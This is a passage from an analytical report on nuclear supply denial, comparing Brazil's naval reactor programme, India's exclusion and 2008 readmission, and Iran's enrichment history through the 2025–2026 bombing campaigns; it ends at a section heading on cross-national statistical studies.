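The navy's submarine project has continued through all these changes. The vessel, named after Álvaro Alberto, would carry conventional weapons and run on a Brazilian reactor, with French help on the rest of the boat under a 2008 agreement. The naval nuclear programme was Brazil's largest military investment in 2025, receiving 4.5 times the previous year's funding (Sputnik Brasil, *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera investimentos e supera Gripen em 2025*, 2026). In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva watched engineers assembling the reactor at the navy's Aramar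 centre and promised more funds (Correia, *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros*, 2026). A month later, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reported that the submarine would be delivered in 2038, thirteen years late, and that the navy was short $194 million a year.

The fuel for Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine poses a problem that ABACC and the IAEA have not yet had to solve. Inspectors cannot board a submarine on patrol to account for its uranium, as they can in a plant or a store, and a navy does not want them to learn the details of its reactor. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for fuel used in propulsion, but Brazil has yet to settle the details with the agencies. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor and again when it comes out, but years may pass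 between the two measurements, and this gap matters more if the fuel is more highly enriched.

No state without nuclear weapons has ever operated a nuclear submarine, so Brazil has no precedent to follow. According to Dalaqua, Brazilian officials also worry that the additional protocol would complicate safeguards on naval fuel. This gives them another reason to refuse it, although naval fuel is where inspectors would most want the wider access the protocol allows.

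## India: denied supply after 1974, readmitted in 2008

Unlike Brazil and Argentina, India carried out a nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied as aid. Foreign suppliers then cut India off from most nuclear trade for 34 years and tightened their rules for everyone else. In 2008 they made an exception for India, although it had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its weapons.

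### What foreign governments supplied

The physicist Homi Bhabha founded India's nuclear programme and planned from the start to master the whole fuel cycle. *Nuclear Power in India* (Ramana, 2006) lists a great deal of early foreign help, though Indian officials have often called the programme self-reliant. Britain provided engineering drawings and enriched fuel for the first research reactor, which started in 1956. An American company prepared blueprints for a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai. Between 1955 and 1974, 1,104 Indian scientists went to American nuclear facilities.

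The most important gift was CIRUS, a research reactor that started in 1960. Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The hydrogen in heavy water carries an extra neutron, so the water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need to buy enriched fuel, and it produces plutonium efficiently.

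Some Canadian diplomats saw that India could use the plutonium in weapons. Their government supplied the reactor anyway because it assumed India would otherwise get one from someone else. India promised to use CIRUS and its heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but Bhabha refused any controls on the spent fuel.

Bhabha accepted inspection when he had to. Safeguards covered two American power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, which ran on imported enriched uranium, and two Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, which used natural uranium. In a 1956 speech he had pointed out that a state could accept inspected foreign projects and apply what it learned to an uninspected parallel programme. India did this with the first Rajasthan reactor, which became the model for the reactors that Indian engineers later built themselves, many of them outside safeguards. Any policy of selling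 technology on conditions has this weakness, because inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium but cannot stop engineers from using their experience elsewhere.

### The decision to test

The United States had warned India in 1970 that it could not tell a "peaceful" nuclear explosion from a weapons test and would regard any such explosion as a breach of their agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. India maintained that it had broken no promise. The Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian research institute, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were then carrying out peaceful explosions of their own. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, so by the regime's definition India had crossed the nuclear threshold.

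In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that India's strongest incentive to conduct a nuclear test might be the status of a nuclear power, according to papers published in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). It listed India's "full awareness" that foreign assistance would be at risk among the arguments against a test. American diplomats in Ottawa thought that pressing India not to test would make a test more likely. In August an intelligence estimate put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The historian George Perkovich conjectures that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi formally approved the final preparations a month later.

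Rivalry with China and Pakistan mattered too. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and Gandhi had received intelligence that Pakistan had decided early in 1972 to seek a weapon. Historians disagree about how important these threats were. A review of Jayita Sarkar's history *Ploughshares and Swords* in Asian Review of Books calls geopolitics the real driving force. According to a review in Biblio, Perkovich considers the threats an enabling cause but not a decisive one, because Indian leaders held no serious strategic discussion before any of the major steps.

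Under the exclusion argument, a state should stop below the threshold to avoid the regime's penalties. India expected to lose foreign help and tested anyway. The test is not evidence that denial leads states to build the bomb, because suppliers had denied India very little before 1974. If anything, the treaty's division of states into two classes may have made a test more attractive by tying a country's status to having exploded a device. India's case is better evidence of what happens when suppliers sell sensitive technology on weak conditions. *Dateline New Delhi* (*Foreign Policy*, 1986) describes India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

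India waited 24 years after its 1974 test before it tested again. It exploded five devices in May 1998, declared itself a nuclear-armed state, and now has an estimated 190 warheads. Perkovich considers its path to the bomb more restrained than any other country's. If penalties had been the main restraint, India would have had less reason to hold back after 1974, since it was already subject to them.

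### How complete the denial was

Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to the test, first met in November 1975, and its guidelines at first required safeguards only on the item sold. The 1978 American law that cut off Argentina went further and required full-scope safeguards, which India refused. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

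India got around some of the supply restrictions. The Soviet Union replaced part of what Canada had supplied, though it sold equipment only under safeguards. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, France took over, followed by China and then Russia. In 1988 the Soviet Union also agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam, on the southern tip of India. Russia began construction in 2002, arguing that the deal predated the 1992 rule. According to Ramana, Indian plants also still bought some components abroad and hired a few foreign consultants.

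Suppliers were strictest in denying India new Western power reactors and uranium for the reactors it kept outside inspection. This hardly affected the weapons programme, because India already had the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010, and a plant to separate its plutonium.

### What India built for itself

When the Canadians left, India had three finished power reactors, two at Tarapur and one in Rajasthan. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, describes completing the Rajasthan station as painful but ultimately rewarding. The second reactor there started in 1980, eight years after the first. Largely Indian-built reactors followed at Madras in the mid-1980s and at Narora in the early 1990s. Engineers later enlarged the original 220-megawatt (MW) design to 540 MW and then to 700 MW. India also built heavy-water plants, centrifuges for enriching uranium, and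 factories for several kinds of reactor fuel.

The aim behind this work was older than the denial. India has little uranium but very large reserves of thorium, a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In 1954 Bhabha presented a plan to use it in three stages, which the government adopted in 1958:

1. Heavy-water reactors burn natural uranium and produce plutonium as a by-product.
2. Breeder reactors burn that plutonium and make more of it. Later they also turn thorium into uranium-233, which can fuel a reactor.
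3. Advanced reactors burn the uranium-233 and draw most of their energy from thorium.

*Nuclear Power in India*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, partly attributes the thorium programme to the trade bans. The programme predates the bans, so they don't explain how it began, but they gave India a strong reason to persist. As in Brazil, officials already wanted the fuel cycle before they were denied supply, and the denial changed how they obtained it.

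The second stage has gone slowly. Work on a small test breeder began in 1971, and its builders expected to finish in 1976, but the reactor did not start up until October 1985. By 2006 it had produced at most 17.5 of its intended 40 MW of heat. The third stage is difficult because uranium-233 made from thorium contains traces of uranium-232, whose decay products emit such penetrating radiation that workers must make the fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding.

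### Counting the cost

India's nuclear officials set ambitious targets for generating capacity, both before and after the denial. The outcomes fell far short every time.

| Target set | Target | Capacity reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 8,000 MW by 1980 | about 600 MW |
| 1962 | 20,000–25,000 MW by 1987 | about 950 MW |
| 1969 | 43,500 MW by 2000 | 2,720 MW |
| 1984 | 10,000 MW by 2000 | 2,720 MW |
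| 1990s | 20,000 MW by 2020 | 6,780 MW |
| 2007 | 40,000 MW by 2020 | 6,780 MW |

Sources differ on some of the figures. Prayas, an Indian research group, puts the capacity in 2000 at only 1,840 MW.

Officials have usually blamed the missed targets on the loss of foreign cooperation. But in 1970, four years before the test, Bhabha's successor Vikram Sarabhai admitted that the programme had "slipped badly in relation to targets", according to RUPE (2010), an Indian research unit. Sarabhai had announced that India must add a station of about 500 MW every year after 1972–73, and its first reactor of that size went online in 2005. The failure to meet the 1984 target is even harder to blame on denial, because the officials who set it had already worked without most foreign suppliers for a decade.

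India's missed targets don't show how much the denial of supply set it back, since India would probably have missed them anyway. In a later article, Ramana accepts that the 1974 test and India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to the shortfall, but also cites the high cost of nuclear electricity compared with coal, the difficulty of the technology, and the decision to spend research money on breeders instead of on improving the heavy-water reactors. Ramana rules out a shortage of money because governments of all parties funded the atomic energy department generously. Tellis agrees that the department's budgets were generous, but finds that governments were much less willing to pay for large reactors, and that orders were too small and irregular for manufacturers to cut costs.

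The effect of denial is easier to see in India's uranium supply. Until the mid-1990s, India's reactors had some of the lowest output in the world relative to their capacity, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to the country's technical isolation. Indian engineers overcame much of this on their own, and average output rose from 60 per cent of capacity in 1995 to 85 per cent in 2001–02. Uranium then ran short, and the average fell to 40 per cent in 2008. The shortage also delayed the start of one new reactor by about 30 months. India could have bought the uranium it lacked if it had had access to the world market. Local opposition also contributed to the shortage by delaying new mines in several states.

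### The exception of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issued a joint statement in Washington. Bush promised to seek changes in American law and international rules to allow "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, to put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, and to continue a moratorium on testing.

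The American motive was mainly strategic. *Faulty Promises* (Perkovich 2005) traces the deal to a few senior officials who wanted a stronger India to balance China and considered India a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. Singh's reasons were more practical. He told parliament that the target in the 1970s had been 10,000 MW and that India had still not reached 3,000. Gupta and Ramana (2019), in The India Forum, add that India was short of uranium, a motive the government mentioned less often.

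Changing the rules took three years. A US law passed in December 2006 let the president waive several statutory requirements for a cooperation agreement with India, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. The two governments announced an agreed text in July 2007. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement soon after.

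India put eight more reactors under safeguards by 2014, in addition to six that were or would be inspected anyway because foreign suppliers had built or designed them. It kept another eight outside, along with its breeders and weapons plants. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the US Senate rejected an amendment that would have required an end to nuclear cooperation if India tested again. Imported uranium indirectly helped the military side, because India could use it to fuel the inspected reactors and reserve its own scarce uranium for the uninspected ones, which can make plutonium for weapons.

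### Output, breeders and the new law

The clearest benefit of readmission was imported uranium. India has bought thousands of tonnes from countries including Kazakhstan, Canada and Russia, and its reactors' average output recovered to about 77 per cent of capacity in 2011–12. A new uranium mill in eastern India accounted for part of the improvement.

Indian officials had spoken of importing 40,000 MW of reactors by 2020, but by 2019 companies had built none as a result of the exception. The five reactors that had started up since 2008 were all begun in 2002 or 2003. In Rediff's *India-US nuclear deal* (2015), Perkovich concluded that none of the promises made ten years earlier had come true. Foreign companies objected to a 2010 Indian law that let the operator reclaim some of the cost of an accident from its suppliers. Gupta and Ramana doubt that the law explains the delay, since the sums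 at stake were tiny compared with the price of a reactor. They point to the expense of the designs on offer and to protests at the proposed sites.

In 2005 Perkovich proposed a narrower bargain that would have let India buy fuel for its civilian reactors while keeping the other restrictions in place. Fuel was almost the only benefit India received from the wider deal, so suppliers could probably have ended most of the hardship while weakening their own rules much less.

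Delays continued after readmission. Workers poured the first concrete for Rajasthan 8, an Indian-designed 700 MW reactor, in July 2011, and construction was expected to take about five and a half years. The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for Indian plant*, 2026). Once it enters service, the state operator will have 25 reactors with a total capacity of 9,480 MW (IANS, *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality*, 2026).

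The first large breeder, a 500 MW prototype near Madras, achieved its first chain reaction in April 2026. Construction began in 2004 and was due to finish in 2010. The reactor is outside safeguards, and plans for two more are well advanced. Tellis argues that the exception removed the reason for the three-stage plan, because India can now buy as much uranium as it needs, probably for less than it costs to mine at home. The atomic energy department still treats the plan as its central purpose, although most of the supply risk that people used to justify it has gone.

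In December 2025 parliament replaced the main nuclear laws with a single act that for the first time allows private companies to build, own and operate power reactors. The state keeps its monopoly on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. Sahdev and Das (2026) defend this choice in *India opened the reactor, not the fuel* on the grounds that those activities are the closest to weapons. The government had granted no private licences by late July 2026 (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules*, 2026), and it published draft rules for comment in August. It now aims for 100,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times today's level.

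### Independence, delay or reward

Indians who believe denial spurs independence can point out that India designs its own reactors and makes their fuel. They make a similar argument about rocket engines and supercomputers. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, written for an Indian think tank, Goswami (2026) argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. Goswami holds that denial works only if several suppliers control the technology tightly, the target cannot easily adapt, and no other partner will sell.

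Other Indian accounts emphasise the damage, such as Delhi Policy Group's *India’s Evolving Nuclear Energy Landscape*, which calls the sanctions a setback to nuclear power. Tellis finds "much truth" in blaming them for delays, but observes that this excuse undermines the claim of self-reliance, since a programme that needed no foreign help would not have suffered much from losing it. Ramana thinks the sanctions were useful to the atomic energy department, which could present routine progress as heroic and blame foreigners for its failures.

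These accounts can be reconciled because independence and output are different things. Denial forced Indian engineers to learn to make what they would otherwise have bought, but it also left them with fewer reactors and less fuel. Under open access, India would probably have had more nuclear power and less experience building it. It would very likely have had reprocessing and breeder reactors anyway, since it had planned both before any supplier refused it anything. Its weapons material came from CIRUS and Trombay, which it had before the denials. The history therefore supports the claim that a determined state can build what suppliers withhold, but gives little support to the claim that withholding technology spreads capability.

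In 2005 Perkovich worried about the lesson other governments would draw from the offer to India. India had refused to join the treaty, carried out nuclear tests, waited, and fulfilled many of its aims "by standing firm all these years". States that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities would see India get much the same trade while keeping inspectors out of its military plants. Perkovich expected China to seek similar favours for its own friends, and China later made a nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan. He also conceded that most states without nuclear weapons would welcome the offer, because they were tired of being denied technology.

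India benefited from its readmission, but few other states could hope for the same treatment. India had over a billion people and a rivalry with China that Washington wanted to encourage. It had also never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no treaty by making bombs. Pakistan, which had not signed either, asked for the same treatment and did not get it. India itself waited 34 years. A government considering the same course would have to expect decades of expensive, unreliable nuclear power and then hope that a great power would eventually need its friendship. The exception probably weakened the regime's claim to treat states by common rules more than it tempted any particular government to leave.

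India considered itself a target of export controls during the Cold War and began to change its policy in the 1990s (Sood 2018, *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*). By early 2018 it had joined three of the four main supplier groups and was seeking admission to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

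## Iran: an enrichment programme under denial and attack

Unlike India, Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the start, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. Suppliers have still refused it more technology than almost any other member, and since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear sites in two campaigns. Iran has usually responded to pressure by enriching more uranium, and to higher levels. As far as inspectors and intelligence agencies know, it has never built a bomb.

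### How Iran lost its suppliers

In the mid-1970s the Shah's government planned to build 23,000 MW of nuclear power in about twenty years, nearly all of it with foreign help. The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the Eurodif consortium's enrichment plant in France in return for a tenth of its output.

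Iran itself caused the first break with its suppliers. The revolutionary government of 1979 regarded the programme as an expensive form of dependence on the West. It cancelled contracts and stopped paying, and the Germans left when one reactor was mostly built. Iran changed its mind a few years later, during its war with Iraq, but Kraftwerk Union refused to finish Bushehr, Eurodif delivered no uranium, and the United States no longer sold fuel for the research reactor it had supplied to Tehran in the 1960s. In 1983 American officials pressed the IAEA to drop a plan to help Iran make uranium hexafluoride for enrichment.

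Washington then put pressure on the remaining suppliers. Argentina provided new fuel for the Tehran reactor but cancelled other sales in 1992. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish Bushehr but dropped the idea of adding a centrifuge plant. In 1997 China abandoned a plan to build a uranium conversion plant, but Iran kept the design information and built the plant itself at Isfahan.

Iran began centrifuge research in 1985, and two years later it bought drawings and sample parts on the black market from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It bought more parts and a newer design in the 1990s. Iran first enriched uranium in a full chain of centrifuges in 2006, 21 years after it started, compared with an average of eight years for a pilot plant. Export controls, the war with Iraq and a suspension of the work from 2003 probably account for some of the difference.

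Iran's history supports the exclusion argument better than Brazil's or India's does. Eurodif would have sold Iran enriched uranium without teaching it how to enrich. The deliveries never came, which gave Iranian officials their best public argument for a domestic plant, that foreigners cannot be trusted to supply fuel. But Iran turned to the black market while Iraq was attacking its troops with chemical weapons, which gave it a possible motive for wanting a bomb that no fuel contract would have removed.

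### The halt of 2003

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building the plant was not in itself a violation. Under the rules that then applied to Iran, a state normally had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains. But Iran had also broken the rules by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

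Iran also had a separate secret project to work on the weapon itself. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared nuclear work was exposed. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort on weapons before the end of 2003, but that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. It found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

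The halt is good evidence that fear of penalties can keep a government below the threshold, as the exclusion argument's third premise requires. American troops had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. But the argument describes a state that builds up to the threshold and stops there, whereas Iran seems to have been working on a bomb and then retreated to latent capability.

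Iran kept its enrichment programme but suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. From December 2003 to February 2006 it also allowed inspectors the wider access of the additional protocol. When the talks failed, it resumed enrichment under inspection, and the Security Council passed resolutions from 2006 to 2010 demanding that it stop. Carlson describes how Iran changed its argument after being forced to open a secret programme to inspectors, and now maintained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave every party a right to any part of the fuel cycle.

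### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that the Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, would run out of fuel by the end of 2010, and asked to buy more. The reactor uses uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, but Iran was then enriching to about 3.5 per cent.

The United States, Russia and France proposed an exchange that October. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, roughly three-quarters of its stock. Russia would enrich the uranium further, and France would make it into fuel and return it about a year later. The suppliers wanted to leave Iran with too little uranium for one bomb while negotiations continued. Iran's negotiators accepted in principle, but politicians of several factions attacked the plan at home, and the government then insisted on a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. The suppliers refused,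 and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent itself.

Brazil and Türkiye revived the idea in May and persuaded Iran to send the 1,200 kilograms to Türkiye. By then Iran's stock had grown to about 2,400 kilograms, so the shipment would have removed only about half, and Iran planned to keep enriching to 20 per cent. The United States rejected the plan, and in June the Security Council imposed new sanctions.

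This episode is the clearest test in Iran's history of whether denial pushes a state to a higher level of capability. Iran requested a specific item on a known date, suppliers would not sell it on ordinary terms, and within months Iran was producing uranium at the level it had requested. The step was also dangerous, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

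The suppliers had, however, offered Iran the fuel on a condition that it turned down, so they had not refused it outright. Iran could not yet make reactor fuel from the new material, and it installed its first home-made fuel plates only in 2012. It had also been secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station. Western leaders revealed the plant in September 2009, and Iran began enriching to 20 per cent there two years later.

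Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent and diluted or converted its 20 per cent stock. Suppliers would have given up little by selling Iran the fuel without conditions. A sale would have removed Iran's justification for enriching further and might well have delayed that step. But Iran was already building Fordow and later traded the 20 per cent material away, so its government was probably taking advantage of the fuel shortage as well as suffering from it.

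### The 2015 agreement and the rise to 60 per cent

Iran, the United States and five other powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years, with only 5,060 of them enriching. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and stop enriching at Fordow. It would also remove the core of an unfinished heavy-water reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

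The negotiators chose the limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time from the two to three months they had estimated to a year or more for the first decade. The Security Council asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for their full duration, in a resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Carlson warned soon after the agreement that the whole problem would return if Iran expanded enrichment by orders of magnitude when the fifteen years ended.

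The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018 President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade, and then exceeded them in stages.

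| Date | What had happened | Highest enrichment level |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Talks with the Europeans failed | about 3.5% |
| February 2010 | The fuel exchange failed | 20% |
| January 2014 | The interim agreement took effect | 5% |
| January 2016 | The 2015 agreement took effect | 3.67% |
| July 2019 | The United States had restored sanctions | 4.5% |
| January 2021 | Assassins had killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist | 20% |
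| April 2021 | Saboteurs had damaged Natanz | 60% |

The last step, enrichment to 60 per cent, is the hardest to defend as civilian because no Iranian reactor needed uranium at that level. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to have accumulated uranium enriched to this level. By 17 May 2025 it held 408.6 kilograms, 133.8 more than the IAEA had reported in February, according to Fortune (2025). One significant quantity at that level is about 42 kilograms, so Iran was adding about one bomb's worth of material a month.

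Iran's enrichment climbed after 2018 in response to lost trade, an assassination and sabotage, not because suppliers refused to sell it technology. It already had the centrifuges it needed. While both sides kept the nuclear deal, which gave Iran conditional access, its programme was small and closely inspected. After Washington abandoned the deal, Iran eventually had enough material for about ten weapons. The deal's caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until 2031, though supporters of the withdrawal can point out that its centrifuge limits were due to start lapsing in early 2026.

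### What the bombing destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States joined on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites.

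The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute saw no remaining way to produce weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium.

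The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, two days after the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva. The IAEA saw in satellite images that bombing had damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab. A structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor was also hit. A memorandum signed in June paused the fighting, but Iran's ambassador to the agency says the United States broke it three weeks later (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but an American naval blockade continued and the two sides had no peace agreement.

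Neither campaign is known to have destroyed the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent and 184.1 kilograms to up to 20 per cent. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 per cent material. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed most of this material was intact (ThePrint), and diplomats said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA had noticed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. After three more months of war, the agency's overall assessment had hardly changed, according to Shafaq News.

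### What inspectors can see

Since June 2025 the agency has had no access to any of the bombed sites. Its only inspections in the third quarter of 2026 were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material. In November it told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the tunnel complex. Inspectors have not visited Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside the country can say how many spare machines Iran has.

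Before the attacks, foreign governments knew how much nearly weapons-grade uranium Iran had and where it was. Iran now has far fewer working centrifuges, but the International Atomic Energy Agency can't rule out that the country has diverted material. A small hidden plant would be enough to enrich Iran's 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade, because it needs so little further enrichment.

Iran and the agency disagree about who is responsible for the loss of access. An Iranian law that took effect in July 2025 suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September but ended the agreement in November, when the board passed a resolution against Iran. Najafi argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them while under attack, and he points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for their safety. This defence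 is fair for the weeks of bombing but much weaker for the eight months between the two campaigns, when Iran still kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. Even then, Iran could reasonably have feared that any visit would help Israel choose new targets.

In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua. The board had last done so twenty years earlier.

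Iran remains in the NPT. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council in August, as suggesting that renewed attacks could lead Iran to withdraw. The head of parliament's national security committee said later in November that members had already registered withdrawal bills and could pass them urgently once the leadership decided (Haqqin's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026)). Another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" on the state broadcaster Press TV. These statements may be attempts to deter another attack, and parliament does not have the power to make the decision itself.

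### Hedging, a slow weapons programme or leverage

In 2014, Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran of King's College London examined Iran as a case of nuclear hedging. Their 2015 article, *Living with Nuclear Hedging*, considered how other governments could manage a hedging state. Much of Iran's later conduct fits their reading. It accumulated enriched uranium far beyond its civilian needs, its officials hinted at a bomb, and it did not start producing weapons-grade uranium even when it could have done so within weeks.

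Israel and the United States justified their attacks by claiming that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. People who suspect a slow weapons programme can cite the secret work before 2003, the concealment of Fordow, the undeclared sites and reports of weapons-related research in 2024. However, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. American intelligence agencies also judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. A government determined to arm would have had little reason to wait for years with enough material for several bombs while its enemies watched the stock grow.

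Leverage best explains when Iran changed its enrichment level. Iran raised the level after sanctions, sabotage or failed talks, and lowered it in 2014 and 2016 in exchange for concessions. Its enriched uranium still gives it leverage because the United States wants Iran to give it up. Negotiations had stalled over the stock by 21 November (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). But Rezaei insists that Iran will not send "a single atom" abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)). Iran sent out most of its low-enriched uranium under the 2015 agreement, so his refusal could be either an opening position or a sign that the weapons option now matters more than sanctions relief.

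Leverage and hedging are compatible motives for enrichment, since a state cannot bargain with an option it doesn't have. Bargaining explains why Iran has changed its level of enrichment, and hedging explains why it has refused to give up enrichment altogether in any deal. Neither explanation helps much in judging Iran's intentions since June 2025, because the evidence is now mostly satellite images and speeches.

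### What other governments might learn

The simplest lesson is that latent capability invites attack. Iran's ability to build a bomb did not protect it, and its attackers gave that ability as their reason for attacking. The second campaign is even more discouraging for hedging states. By February 2026 Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins and it was negotiating. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center told Scientific American that Iran's leaders had not seemed keen to rebuild quickly. Iran still had its stockpile and knowledge, and the United States and Israel attacked anyway. They also had other aims in the war, but a hedging state can no longer assume that being weakened will make it safe.

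The histories of North Korea and Libya do not clearly show that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb, though some will conclude that it was. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and nobody has bombed its plants. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its centrifuge equipment, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. But North Korea could already devastate Seoul with artillery and had China as an ally, which helped to deter an American strike in 1994, before it had tested a weapon. Iran lacked comparable protection. Moving from 60 per cent uranium to a usable weapon would have taken it at least months, and if Israel had discovered the attempt, the bombing would probably have come sooner.

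The lesson also applies only to states with enemies as determined as Iran's. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants that nobody threatens to bomb, so capability alone did not cause the attacks. A state with such an enemy may find it more practical to hide its programme. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret enrichment programme. Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, apparently did not rebuild, perhaps partly because it had less money and soon fell into civil war.

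Iran's inspected plants were known targets, and inspectors had access to all its declared nuclear sites until the attacks began. On the first day of the attacks, the IAEA's director general reminded the board that the agency's member states had called any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter. This did not protect the plants, and a government considering its own enrichment plant now has less reason to believe that openness to inspection will keep it safe.

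## What comparisons across many states show

The histories of Japan, Brazil, Argentina, India and Iran cover only states that wanted much of the nuclear fuel cycle. Statistical studies can include the many states that wanted little of it. Researchers usually treat each country in each year as one observation, and record whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a bomb. They then estimate how the chance of either event varies with foreign help, industry, hostile neighbours or powerful allies. Few of these observations include either event, since only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000.

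The studies don't test the exclusion argument directly. Most count weapons or weapons programmes, whereas the argument is about latent capability. Most also record the help suppliers gave but not the requests they turned down, so a country without help may have been refused or may never have asked.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design

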